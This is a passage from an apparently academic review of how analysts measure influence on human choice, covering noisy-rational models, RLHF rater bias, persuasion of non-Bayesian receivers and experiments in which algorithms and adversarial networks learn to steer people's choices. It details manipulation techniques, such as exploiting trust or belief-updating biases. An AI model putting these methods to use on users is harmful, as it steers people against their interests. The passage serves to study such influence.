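P(keep) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (u + δ))),

where δ is the amount that the frame or anchor adds to the apparent value of keeping. The loss wording has a δ of $8 in the example. If seeing an irrelevant high number raised a customer's estimate of the benefit from $8 to $11, δ would be $3 and 55% would stay. Lowering β makes choices more scattered, but it can't move them towards a particular number.

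Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, generalises the idea of a changing β by replacing the constant with a function β(s) of the situation s, so each screen could have its own level of care. But β and utility enter the formula only as a product, so a customer with β = 0.2 who loses $2 by staying behaves exactly like one with β = 0.4 who loses $1. Lerner acknowledges that data from one person can't separate the two, and proposes observing several people who share a goal but differ in where they make mistakes, then treating whatever they have in common as the goal. But if everyone responds to the loss wording in the same way, this method would treat that shared bias as part of what they want. Lerner recovered the right values for simulated people in a small grid, but didn't manage to run the planned experiments on human data.

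The difference between noise and a shift also matters when developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of answers, and developers fit a "reward model" to those choices using the two-option Boltzmann formula, called the Bradley–Terry model. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) model how a rater's state, such as stress from reading distressing material, affects their valuation of answers. Independent effects centred on the rater's stable preference behave like noise and fade as labels accumulate, but persistent effects in one direction remain in the reward model.

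The subscription example shows the same contrast. If a customer's mood is equally likely to add $3 to the apparent value of staying or subtract $3 from it, 41% stay and the inferred value is about −$1.80, close to the true value. If the mood always adds $3, 55% stay and the inferred value is +$1. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present their account as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and don't show that rater fatigue or stress has shifted any real reward model.

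### Simulations and human data

Most tests of these models come from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm uses a person's behaviour to infer the rewards they are pursuing. The studies measure errors in inferred preferences, and those errors will carry over to any influence measure that starts from inferred preferences.

*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) simulated a taxi driver who plans with familiar routes, such as driving to work first and continuing from there. An algorithm that assumed the driver was a Boltzmann planner choosing one move at a time assigned less probability to the driver's true reward as it received more journeys, because every journey repeated the same error and more data couldn't correct it.

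Another test used Wikispeedia, a game in which people click through Wikipedia links to reach a target page. The task was to tell the player's real target from another page equally far away, using only the early clicks. The plain Boltzmann model was right 62% of the time on average, and a model in which players also navigate towards familiar hub pages was right 66% of the time. Without the hubs, changing β, which sets the amount of noise, made almost no difference to how well the model fitted the games. The gain is modest, but it was measured on human players, and adjusting the noise couldn't have produced it.

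In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated a wider range of biases by altering individual parts of the standard equation for planning ahead. For instance, loss-averse simulated people gave losses extra weight, and short-sighted ones ignored distant rewards. In 20 small random environments, an algorithm had to infer each person's reward from 64 possibilities. When it treated a biased person as noisily rational, its estimate could end up further from the truth than if it had ignored the behaviour.

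In one example, the algorithm misreads a bias as a preference. A short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The Boltzmann model can explain this only if the nearby reward is worth nearly as much to them as the larger one, so the algorithm infers that it is. The algorithm often did much better when it was given the right type of bias, even with the wrong strength. When modelled correctly, a biased person's behaviour sometimes revealed more about their reward than a rational person's did, although loss aversion never gave this advantage in the random environments.

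Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested whether a better estimate of β would be enough. They gave simulated people known goals, estimated β from their behaviour, then used that β to infer unknown goals. The fitted β worked better than a default of 1 for short-sighted people and for people who focus on the most intense moment of an experience, but not for people who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Even where it helped, the results were often much worse than with a correct model of the bias.

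The researchers also tested seven real people, who found it hard to demonstrate what they wanted because the controls were deliberately slippery. Fitting β improved the inferences from these demonstrations, which is encouraging for the noise model. But slippery controls produce the kind of clumsy error that β is designed to represent, so the result provides little evidence about framing.

Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it, because a high β turns every mistake into strong evidence about preferences. In the subscription example with β at 0.2, a click on "keep" is about twice as likely from someone who gains $6 by staying as from someone who loses $2. With β at 2, it is about 56 times as likely. An analyst who can't measure β should therefore guess low. This weakens the conclusions about preferences, but the analysis still attributes no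 influence to the wording.

Researchers invented the biases in these simulations. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) used records of real people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. The players' goal is known, so their mistakes can't be interpreted as unusual preferences. In all three kitchen layouts, the Boltzmann model predicted a player's next move no better than random guessing. The model treats each mistake as independent of the last, but players made the same mistake repeatedly.

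Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative applies the Boltzmann formula to whole strategies. If a commuter takes a slow route four days running, the ordinary model still predicts the fast route on the fifth, while theirs predicts the slow one again. In a game, their model predicted people's moves from less than three minutes of play nearly as well as a model trained on far more human data. On the cancellation screens, it would start with the same prediction for both wordings, because the payoffs are identical. It could learn that a particular customer tends to stay after the loss wording only by observing that customer's response.

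Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive exact conditions for how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before they lead to false conclusions about reward, so a wrong model isn't always harmful. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) reanalyses three sets of human experiments and strongly rejects the hypothesis that every participant is a Bayesian, even a noisy one. A Boltzmann-type model with more flexible beliefs approximated their behaviour well, but people seemed to follow different rules in different experimental designs, so a model fitted on one screen may not apply to another.

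Bradley–Terry reward models depend on this kind of transfer. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) notes that standard RLHF treats preferences collected under different framings as interchangeable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistency in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. If the annotators had shared an opinion and made independent errors, those errors should mostly have cancelled out. But the removed annotators may also have held different opinions, so error may not explain the whole change.

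Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) offer the most direct test of a changing β in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. For each of about 29,000 questions designed to elicit cognitive biases, they paired a sound answer with a biased one and simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer 75% of the time. A language model trained on these labels with a β of 1 gave the sound answer only 1.8% of the time, down from 42.4% before training. Other constant values of β did no better, because under the Boltzmann formula a 75% preference implies a reward gap of ln(3)/β in favour of the biased answer. Changing β rescales this gap but does not reverse it. When the labels were evenly split, the trained model gave the sound answer 47.9% of the time.

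Horter and colleagues did much better by using another language model to estimate how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and lowering β for those it rated likely. Accuracy rose to 67.6% with the same three-to-one labels. But this β depends on the annotator's answer as well as the question, so it works as a filter that discounts choices judged likely to be biased. The information about bias comes from the judging model, and accuracy improved by at most one point for the four biases that this model detected barely better than chance, or worse.

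Such a filter can also identify the better option without showing how much better it is. If an analyst gave no weight to customers who stayed after the loss wording, only the customers who cancelled would count, and the estimated benefit of cancelling would grow without limit.

### The cost of thinking as a defence of the rational model

Defenders of the rational approach can reply that these models leave out the time and effort that thinking takes. Economists who study "rational inattention" assume that people attend to things only when doing so is worth the effort. Cognitive scientists who use "resource-rational analysis" ask which mental shortcuts make the best use of limited time and computation. On this view, noise and many apparent biases are what a mind would produce if it used its limited resources optimally.

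The noise follows from a short derivation. Suppose that a person begins with an inclination p₀(a) towards each option a, and that moving away from it takes effort. The person chooses probabilities p(a) to maximise

Σ p(a) × u(a) − (1/β) × Σ p(a) × ln(p(a) / p₀(a)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second, called relative entropy, measures how far the final probabilities have moved from the starting ones. The best solution is

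p(a) = p₀(a) × exp(β × u(a)) / Σ p₀(b) × exp(β × u(b)), summed over all options b.

If the person starts out indifferent, this is the Boltzmann formula. Cundy and Filan credit Ortega and Braun with this kind of derivation, in which β represents the energy available for working out which actions are best. A customer with a β of 0.2 who mistakenly keeps the service 40% of the time may be reasonably saving effort, since only $2 is at stake.

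A similar argument can explain anchoring. Suppose a person estimates a value by starting from a number they have just seen and adjusting it. Each step halves the error but costs 75 cents of effort, and each dollar of error costs a dollar. Someone who starts $8 too high will adjust until the error is $1, then stop, because the next step would save only 50 cents. Someone who starts $8 too low will stop $1 below the true value. Their estimates differ by $2 because they started from different irrelevant numbers, although neither person could have done better given the cost of adjusting.

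A measure built on this model would count some influence that the ordinary Boltzmann model misses. A confusing cancellation page makes thinking take more effort, which measurably lowers β. The loss wording could work through the starting inclination p₀. If the wording raises customers' initial inclination to stay from 50% to 83%, 77% of them stay with β at 0.2 and a true value of −$2. The measure would record all 37 points.

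The analyst still needs a reason for p₀ to depend on the wording. Perhaps warnings usually precede real mistakes, such as deleting a file, so people sensibly hesitate at them. A company can exploit this habit by showing a warning when there is nothing to warn about. But, as with information leakage, this reason does not apply to a person who knows that the company chose the wording at random. If the analyst simply sets p₀ for each screen to match the data, the model can reproduce any pair of shares, but it is then effectively a behavioural model.

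Choice data may not reveal, in general, whether people who almost fit the rational model are noisy utility maximisers or follow a different rule exactly. *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* (2026) offers little hope of a definitive answer that applies everywhere. Comparing people's choices with simulated random ones narrows the possibilities, and most of the approximate rational explanations in the paper's two datasets pass that check.

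Specific versions of the two accounts can still make different predictions. Suppose the customer must decide about a whole year at once, paying $120 for $96 of benefit. If the loss wording only changes the customer's starting inclination, the $24 loss justifies more thought and about 4% of customers stay. If the wording doubles the weight of the benefit, staying looks $72 better than cancelling and almost everyone stays. Varying the stakes in an experiment could therefore show whether the influence comes from inattention or from a distorted valuation, because higher stakes should reduce inattention but could make the distortion worse.

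## When the error runs the other way: people who update their beliefs badly

Measures that assume people are rational can also be wrong when a message contains evidence. They assume that people learn as much from the evidence as Bayes' rule prescribes, so they overestimate the message's influence on anyone who learns less.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how far evidence can move a rational person, using the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. The judge initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and convicts only if that chance reaches 50%. The prosecutor can't lie about the results of an investigation but can choose which investigation to run, and the judge knows which one it was. If the investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, half of the incriminated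 defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although only 30% are guilty.

### The most that evidence can achieve

The subscription company can do something similar if customers don't know what the service is worth to them. Suppose it still costs $10 a month, and each customer thinks there is a 25% chance that the benefit is $14 and a 75% chance that it is $4. The expected benefit is $6.50, so without more information they all cancel. Keeping the service is worthwhile only for a customer who thinks the chance of the $14 benefit is at least 60%, because 0.6 × $14 + 0.4 × $4 = $10.

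The company can tell from viewing records which customers get the high benefit. It decides in advance who will see the message "worth keeping", and customers know the rule. Out of 1,000 customers, it shows the message to all 250 with a high benefit and to 167 of the 750 with a low one. A customer who sees it should put the chance of a high benefit at 250/417, or 60%, and keep the service. The other 583 learn that their benefit is low, and cancel.

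No other rule persuades more people. A rational receiver's average belief after the messages must equal the prior, the belief they started with. Here 41.7% of customers end up at 60% and the rest at 0%, which averages 25%. Every persuaded customer must reach at least 60%, so the persuaded share can't exceed 0.25/0.60, or about 42%. Since everyone would have cancelled without the message, the rational model puts the company's maximum influence at 42 percentage points.

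### Customers who move too little or too far

Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, use the same prior and threshold to study people who move only part of the way towards the Bayesian belief:

belief = (1 − α) × prior + α × Bayesian belief.

An α of 1 describes a Bayesian, and an α of 0 describes someone who ignores the evidence. People may discount advice from algorithms in this way, for example when an online marketplace warns a merchant that an order could be fraudulent.

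With α at 0.7, a message that should raise a customer's belief from 25% to 60% raises it only to 49.5%. To reach 60%, the message has to justify a belief of 75%, since 0.25 + 0.7 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.60. The company can then include only 83 low-benefit customers alongside the 250 with a high benefit. Its maximum falls to 0.25/0.75, or 33%, so the rational model overestimates it by about 8 percentage points.

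The overcount is much larger if the company, like the analyst, mistakenly assumes that customers are Bayesian. A message designed for Bayesian customers would leave those with an α of 0.7 at 49.5%, so they would all cancel, and the model would predict 42 points of influence where there was none. If α is below about 0.47, no single message can work, because even conclusive proof of a high benefit leaves the customer below 60%.

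Overreaction has the opposite effect. Pan and colleagues' model stops at an α of 1, so the following example extends their formula and is not one of their results. Suppose α is 1.4 and beliefs are kept between 0 and 1. A message that justifies a belief of 50% now moves the customer's belief to 0.25 + 1.4 × 0.25 = 60%. The company can show it to the 250 high-benefit customers and 250 low-benefit ones, so half of all customers keep the service. The rational model underestimates this share by about 8 percentage points.

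### Other distortions of belief

*Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) extends the theory to a large class of biases called systematic distortions, in which a person's belief after a message depends only on the prior and on the belief a Bayesian would have reached. These biases include moving a fixed fraction of the way from the prior to the Bayesian belief, some forms of confirmation bias, and starting from a different prior.

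A sender facing such a person can find the best message with a graph. The horizontal axis shows the Bayesian belief, and the vertical axis shows what the sender gains once the person has distorted that belief and acted on it. For the subscription company, the gain is 0 below the belief at which customers switch and 1 from there on. A message that splits customers into two groups corresponds to a straight line between two points on the graph, and the company's average gain is the line's height at the prior. The best line runs from a belief of 0 to the switching point. A bias changes the best message by moving the switching point, from 60% to 75% when α is 0.7 and from 60% to 50% when α is 1.4.

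Base-rate neglect moves it too. A person with this bias gives too little weight to what they believed before the message. A rule that David Grether proposed in 1980 represents it using odds:

new odds = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the message is when the benefit is high than when it is low. A Bayesian has a = b = 1. Someone who neglects base rates has a below 1, and someone who underreacts to evidence has b below 1. If a = 0.5 and b = 1, a customer switches after a message that justifies a belief of only 46%, and the company can persuade 54% of customers.

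The table applies these rules to the subscription. The last column shows the average effect of the company's best message on a customer, compared with receiving no message.

| Customer | Belief the message must justify | Largest share who keep the service | Average gain or loss per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 60% | 42% | $0 |
| Underreacts strongly (α = 0.4) | No message is enough | 0% | $0 |
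| Underreacts (α = 0.7) | 75% | 33% | +$0.50 |
| Overreacts (α = 1.4) | 50% | 50% | −$0.50 |
| Neglects base rates (a = 0.5) | 46% | 54% | −$0.73 |

Customers with an α of 0.7 do better than Bayesian ones because the company has to send them a more accurate message. De Clippel and Zhang likewise find that a customer can be better off on average when biased against a firm's product.

The direction of the error can depend on the prior as well as the bias. Base-rate neglect pulls beliefs towards 50%, which helps the company here because customers start at 25%. If they started at 75% and needed to reach 90%, the same bias would lower the company's maximum from 83% to 80%.

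De Clippel and Zhang show that a sender is best off with a gullible person who adopts any suggested belief, and worst off with a stubborn one who never updates. They also prove that no systematic distortion between these extremes is better for the sender than another under all possible goals of the sender and receiver, provided that different Bayesian beliefs always lead to different distorted ones. Bayesian updating therefore isn't always better or worse for the sender than any other such rule. A doctor who wants only what is best for a patient does at least as well with a Bayesian patient as with any other, whereas the subscription company would prefer customers who overreact. Rules can sometimes be ranked when the sender wants the same action whatever the facts, as the company does.

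*Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) studies how biases change the form of the best message. In its generalisation of Grether's rule, how a person distorts the evidence affects that form and can greatly change which facts the sender reveals in full, while distortions of prior probabilities make no qualitative difference.

Gullibility can matter even when an auditor checks the forecaster's honesty. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, consider people who take forecasts at face value. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. The forecaster in their model may miss this standard by a small amount on average. If its gain depends only on the forecast people receive, its best strategy is to overstate high probabilities, understate low ones and stay accurate in between.

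Suppose the probabilities the subscription company gives its customers may be off by an average of 5 percentage points. The company could tell half of its customers that they have a 60% chance of a high benefit when the true figure is 50%, and correctly tell the other half that they have no chance. Half of all customers would then keep the service, compared with 42% under perfect calibration, so an error that looks small in an audit would give the company 8 more percentage points of influence.

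### Splitting evidence over time

A Bayesian reaches the same belief whether evidence arrives all at once or piece by piece. In a rational model, a sender therefore gains no influence from timing or repetition, although both can matter when people update badly.

*Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) shows this for people who underreact. Its model assumes that a person's belief after one message becomes their prior for the next. No single message can persuade the customers with an α of 0.4. Conclusive proof of a high benefit raises their belief in it from 25% to 55%, and a second proof raises it to 73%, so they keep the service. By repeating the proof, the company can persuade at least the 25% of customers who really do get the high benefit.

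Instalments can also let the company try again with customers it failed to persuade. Customers with an α of 0.7 who learn that their benefit is low should rule out a high one, but their belief that it is high falls only to 7.5%. The company can then send a second round of messages in which "worth keeping" goes to every high-benefit customer and about 1.7% of the others. All the remaining customers actually have a low benefit, so this persuades that share of them, or another 1.1% of all customers, and raises the total from 33.3% to 34.5%. Azrieli and Das point to a further source of gains. After the first message, the sender and the receiver hold different beliefs, so the receiver's final beliefs no longer have to average out to the original prior.

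Azrieli and Das prove that a sender who wants one of two actions regardless of the facts always gains from sending information in instalments when the receiver underreacts to it by a fixed fraction. The gain need not come at the receiver's expense. When sender and receiver share the same goals, repetition can correct the underreaction, and Azrieli and Das identify when it helps both.

But not every form of underreaction makes timing useful. Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, proves that, under mild conditions, whether timing helps depends on "divisibility": a person reaches the same belief whether they process two messages together or one after the other. Grether's rule has this property when a is 1, even if b is not. With b at 0.7, the company could persuade 34% of customers with one message, almost the same as the 33% for an α of 0.7, but it would gain nothing by splitting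 the evidence. An experiment with a single message might not distinguish these two kinds of customer, although they respond differently to repetition.

Base-rate neglect can make even an empty message useful to its sender. Kobayashi uses the example of the prosecutor and the judge to show that the prosecutor gains from adding a step only when a is below 1. With a at 0.5 and b at 1, the best single investigation secures convictions in 76% of cases, compared with 60% for a Bayesian judge. If the prosecutor first presents a report that contains no evidence, the judge gives too little weight to the prior, and their estimate of the probability of guilt moves from 30% towards 50%. The prosecutor can then secure convictions in 87% of cases. A measure that counts only information would assign the empty report zero influence.

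Repetition is even more powerful with people who treat copies of a message as independent evidence, a bias called correlation neglect. This is not a systematic distortion, because the resulting belief depends on how many copies the person receives. Suppose a high-benefit customer is 1.5 times as likely as a low-benefit one to receive a certain message. The first copy should raise a customer's belief that they are high-benefit from 25% to 33%, and further copies should change nothing. A customer who counts each copy separately passes 60% after the fourth. Azrieli and Das cite a proof by Levy and colleagues that a sender can exploit this bias to produce any pattern of beliefs. By contrast, a sender facing someone who only underreacts has limited power, however many messages they send.

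### Learning a bias from people's choices

These calculations assume the sender knows the bias. Pan and colleagues ask how quickly a sender could learn α by watching what people do. In each round, the sender picks a rule for sending messages, sends one and sees how the receiver acts. The sender knows the prior and what each side wants, but never observes the receiver's beliefs.

The obvious method is binary search, which tests the middle of the range of possible values and discards half of it each time. Pan and colleagues improve on it by using the fact that one of the two possible mistakes is much worse than the other. A company that overestimates how stubborn its customers are sends a more accurate message than it needs to and loses a few subscriptions, but if it underestimates their stubbornness, the message persuades nobody.

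Their method therefore approaches the true value from the cautious side. Suppose α is 0.7. The company starts at 0.47, the lowest value at which persuasion is possible, and tries a step of 1/2. Its guess of 0.97 fails. It returns to 0.47 and squares the step to get 1/4, but 0.72 also fails. With the next step, 1/16, guesses of 0.53, 0.59 and 0.65 all succeed. The company now knows α is between 0.65 and 0.72, and continues from 0.65 in steps of 1/256.

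Pan and colleagues measure performance by regret, meaning here the expected number of subscriptions lost compared with a company that knew α from the start. Over T rounds, regret under their method grows no faster than log log T, and they prove that no method can achieve a slower rate of growth. Squaring the number of rounds, say from a thousand to a million, adds only 1 to log log T (in base 2). The constants in their proofs imply that the company would lose at most about 21 subscriptions over a thousand rounds and 25 over a million. For binary search, the corresponding limits are about 22 and 42. A company that knew α would win roughly 333,000 subscriptions in a million rounds, so a loss of 25 is very small.

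The result extends to any finite number of facts and actions, but it requires α to stay fixed, either because the sender keeps meeting the same person or because everyone has the same bias. If the sender also has to learn the prior, regret in the general case grows at least as fast as log T. The proofs and simulation concern people who follow the formula exactly. Real customers also make random errors, which would slow the sender's learning.

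### Whether the receiver is worse off

Pan and colleagues prove that, in their model, persuasion never leaves the receiver worse off on average than no persuasion, even when the sender has learned the receiver's bias. This is because someone who underreacts to evidence always ends up with a belief between their prior and the Bayesian belief. If the evidence persuades them to abandon their original choice, it would have persuaded a Bayesian too.

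This argument holds only if α is at most 1. A person who overreacts can switch when the evidence doesn't justify it, which is why customers with an α of 1.4 lose an average of $0.50 in the table. The proof also assumes that the receiver has an accurate prior and judges the payoffs correctly. "No persuasion" is also a low standard, because the company's best message leaves Bayesian customers no better off than if it had said nothing, while telling everyone the truth would gain them an average of $1.

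Within these limits, a receiver can gain or lose when the sender knows about their bias. In an example from Pan and colleagues with three possible actions, a receiver with an α of 0.2 gets an average payoff of 0.33 if the sender knows α, and 0 if the sender assumes the receiver is Bayesian. When α is 1/3, the receiver gets 0.25 from the sender who knows α and 0.30 from the mistaken one, because the mistaken sender provides stronger evidence than necessary.

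### Which biases give a persuader more power

When a sender wants people to do something their current beliefs don't support, underreaction weakens the effect of a single message. Overreaction, correlation neglect and taking forecasts at face value strengthen it. Base-rate neglect strengthens it when the fact that would justify the action seems unlikely, as in the subscription example, and can weaken it when that fact already seems likely.

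The biases that reduce a persuader's power are not rare. Azrieli and Das describe underreaction to new information as well documented in experiments, and Kobayashi cites laboratory evidence for both underreaction and base-rate neglect, which can occur in the same person. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.7 in Grether's rule, the company could persuade 44% of customers, compared with 42% if they were Bayesians. The rational model's estimate of the influence would be nearly right, even though its description of how these customers think would be wrong.

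In all of these models, errors distort what people believe but not what they value, so the models don't cover loss aversion or frames that carry no evidence. Loss aversion could work in either direction. If customers gave double weight to the $6 they would lose by keeping a low-benefit subscription, they would need to be 75% sure of a high benefit, and the company's maximum would fall to 33%. But if the loss wording on the cancellation screen doubled the weight of the benefits, the expected $6.50 would feel like $13, and customers would keep the service without any evidence.

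## Laboratory experiments in which algorithms learn to steer choices

The persuaders in these models influence people by choosing what to tell them, but an algorithm can also influence people by controlling when their choices are rewarded. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced the Choice Engineering Competition to find out how well this works. Each online worker who takes part makes 100 choices between two options and wins one cent whenever the chosen option carries a reward. Researchers submit algorithms that decide when the rewards appear, and the algorithm that gets people to choose a designated target option most often wins.

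Every algorithm must place exactly 25 rewards on each option. On any trial it can reward one option, both or neither. Participants don't know this rule, and they see only whether the option they picked gave a reward. Dan and Loewenstein compare the problem to organising a seminar with a different guest speaker each week. The organiser has a fixed set of speakers, some more interesting than others, but can affect how many students keep coming by changing the speakers' order.

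### Equal payoffs, unequal choices

Someone who always picks the target earns 25 cents, and so does someone who always picks the other option. More generally, a person who picks the target with probability p, regardless of where the rewards are, expects to earn

25p + 25(1 − p) = 25 cents.

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 leaves this figure unchanged. An influence measure based on total payoffs would therefore show no influence, although the share of choices has moved by 20 percentage points. The noisily rational model also misses this shift, because if an analyst enters the true average value of each option, the two utilities are equal and the formula predicts a 50% share for each option at every β.

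The rules allow about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways of placing the rewards in advance, far too many to test on people. Dan and Loewenstein used simulations to show how a model of the chooser could narrow the search. Their simulated people followed Q-learning, a standard model in which a person estimates the reward from each option, updates that estimate after each outcome, and more often chooses the option with the higher estimate.

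A reward schedule optimised for Q-learners got them to choose the target option 64% of the time. A simple rule of thumb, which put all the target's rewards in the first 25 trials and all the other option's rewards in the last 25, achieved 55%. A schedule optimised for CATIE, a different model of choice, achieved 53%. An algorithm that adapted to each choice reached 70% when it was built on the right model of the learner, but 52% when it was built on the wrong one.

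CATIE was the wrong model only because the simulated people were Q-learners. Its name stands for contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration, and it combines several habits of choice, such as repeating what one did last time. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) reports that when the organisers ran the contest with real people, a schedule built on a quantitative model steered them best. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), that model was CATIE, and its schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and on psychological intuition.

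### Steering with a pattern

An algorithm based on a simple psychological idea did better still. In *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe their competition entry, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"). They guessed that people enjoy finding and following a pattern even when it doesn't earn them more. The 262 people who faced RaCaS, out of 3,521 in the competition, chose the target 69.8% of the time.

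Two slightly different versions of RaCaS scored 70.4% and 69.2% with separate participants, so the high scores are unlikely to be due to luck. The confidence intervals for their lead over the best schedule fixed in advance imply that this schedule scored about 65%. Dan and colleagues' conclusion that quantitative models work best therefore probably applies only to fixed schedules.

RaCaS first rewards every second click on the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, before shortening the interval again towards the end. Someone who keeps clicking on the target can learn to predict the next reward. If the person clicks on the other option, the sequence pauses until they return to the target. After ten unrewarded clicks in a row, the algorithm switches to an easier pattern to draw the person back.

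RaCaS also has to place 25 rewards on the other option. It puts many of them on trials where the person is about to collect a reward from the target, so few people find them, and it leaves the rest until the end. The average participant got about three quarters of their rewards from the target. Together with the choice shares, this implies roughly 27 rewards per 100 clicks on the target and 21 per 100 on the other option, although both options had the same number of rewards available.

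Participants earned about 25.4 cents on average, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 25 cents they would expect from clicking at random. If random clicking is the baseline, a payoff-based measure would miss almost all of the 20-point effect. If the baseline is instead what people earned when facing the other algorithms, which was at least 3 cents more, the measure would record a loss. Within the RaCaS group, people who split their choices fairly evenly earned 28 cents, compared with 24.6 cents for everyone else.

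### Training one network to exploit another

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues designed their tactics by hand. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, had already shown that a neural network can discover such tactics for itself. Training it directly on people would have taken too long, so they first built a substitute for the person:

1. They collected choices from people doing the task under ordinary conditions. For the two-option task, they used existing records from 484 people.
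2. They trained a "learner model" on these records. This network takes in each choice and its outcome, keeps a numerical summary of the history so far, and predicts the person's next choice.
3. They froze the learner model and trained a second network, the adversary, against it. In the two-option task, the adversary reads the summary and decides which options will pay on the next trial. It scores a point each time the simulated person picks the target, and over many thousands of simulated trials it learns which placements score best.
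4. They then put the adversary to work on new people. The learner model no longer makes choices, but it follows each person's real choices and keeps the summary up to date for the adversary.

Dezfouli and colleagues applied this method to three tasks. In the second, they left out the summary, so the adversary couldn't react to individual people.

| Task | What the adversary controlled | What stayed fixed | Result |
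|---|---|---|---|
| 100 choices between two options | When each option paid | 25 rewards per option | 157 people chose the target 70% of the time |
| 350 signals to press a key or hold back | The order of the signals | The number of each signal | 139 people averaged 11.7 errors, compared with 9.5 for a random order |
| Ten rounds of a trust game | How much of each investment to repay | The rules, but not the payoffs | The adversary earned significantly more from 209 people than random repayments did |

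In simulations of the two-option task, the adversary places rewards on the target when the person is likely to pick it, and on the other option when the person is unlikely to pick that one. If the person starts choosing the other option, the adversary briefly rewards the target more often. It also exploits people who tend to alternate. After they try the other option and get no reward, they usually return to the target on the next trial, so the adversary places a reward on the other option then, and they miss it.

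These tactics depend heavily on how people learn. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested the adversary trained on human choices against simulated Q-learners, it got them to choose the target option only 55.2% of the time. An analyst who modelled people as those Q-learners would predict an influence of about 5 percentage points, a quarter of the 20 points observed in real people. Q-learning resembles the noisily rational model, except that people learn the values as they go, so a measure that allows for both learning and random error may still greatly underestimate influence. However, the comparison used a single set of Q-learning parameters, and others might describe people better.

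The key-pressing task also keeps payoffs equal, since participants received a flat 40 cents however many errors they made. They had to press the space bar when they saw a common signal and hold back when they saw a rare one, which happened one time in ten. People in the original data made more mistakes on rare signals as the task went on, so the adversary moved more of those signals towards the end. It still spread them out, because putting them all at the end would probably have made people more alert. The 23% increase in errors could reflect fatigue or a growing habit of pressing the key. It could also reflect a reasonable expectation, because someone who has seen few rare signals has less reason to prepare for the next one. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

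Only the trust game lets the adversary change people's payoffs. In each round, the person receives 20 units and decides how much to invest. The investment triples, and the adversary chooses how much to give back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. But generous repayments make investing worthwhile and are some evidence of good faith, so they could persuade a rational person to invest too. The experiment shows that the adversary can exploit people's trust, but not that trusting it was a bias. When Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary to equalise the players' earnings, the gap in earnings narrowed, so the same method can also benefit the person it influences.

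### Would a rational learner be steered too?

The same objection applies to the two-option task. Unlike the loss wording on the cancellation screen, a reward gives people new information about the option that produced it. A Bayesian who expects each option to produce rewards at a steady rate would also respond to the order of rewards.

The rule-of-thumb schedule from the 2019 simulations shows how large this response can be. Suppose a Bayesian initially considers every reward rate from 0 to 100% equally likely for both options, and always picks the option with the higher estimated rate. After s rewards in n tries, the estimate is

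(s + 1) / (n + 2).

If this person tries the target first, they win 25 times in a row and estimate its rate at 26/27, or 96%. The target then stops giving rewards, but the estimate takes another 25 failures to fall to 26/52, or 50%, the same as their estimate for the option they haven't tried. They try that option once and win nothing, because its rewards don't begin until trial 76. Its estimated rate falls to a third, so they return to the target for about 26 more trials. In total they choose the target 76 or 77 times. A person who tries the other option first chooses the target 74 or 98 times, depending on how they break a tie.

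If a coin toss settles ties, the average is about 81%. The schedule therefore moves this Bayesian by 31 percentage points, compared with 5 for the simulated Q-learners. A learner who planned ahead might explore more and be easier to win back, but this kind of effect doesn't require a bias.

The early rewards matter so much because a Bayesian's estimates become harder to move as evidence builds up. In this example, the first outcome moves the estimate a third of the way towards what the person has just seen, while the twenty-sixth moves it only 1/28 of the way. Analysts often fit Q-learning models in which this fraction stays constant. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) shows that fitting such models to unbiased Bayesian learners makes the learners appear to give more weight to good news and to outcomes that confirm their choices, although they do neither.

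Neither Dezfouli and colleagues nor Shani-Narkiss and colleagues measured how much of their 20-point effects a Bayesian would show. With RaCaS, people's experience suggested that the target was more rewarding, so a Bayesian who expected steady reward rates might prefer it at least as strongly as they did. Someone who has noticed that every third click on the target is rewarded is also right about when the next reward will come. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues interpret their result as an attraction to regularity, but say they can't rule out other explanations, such as a dislike of risk or ambiguity.

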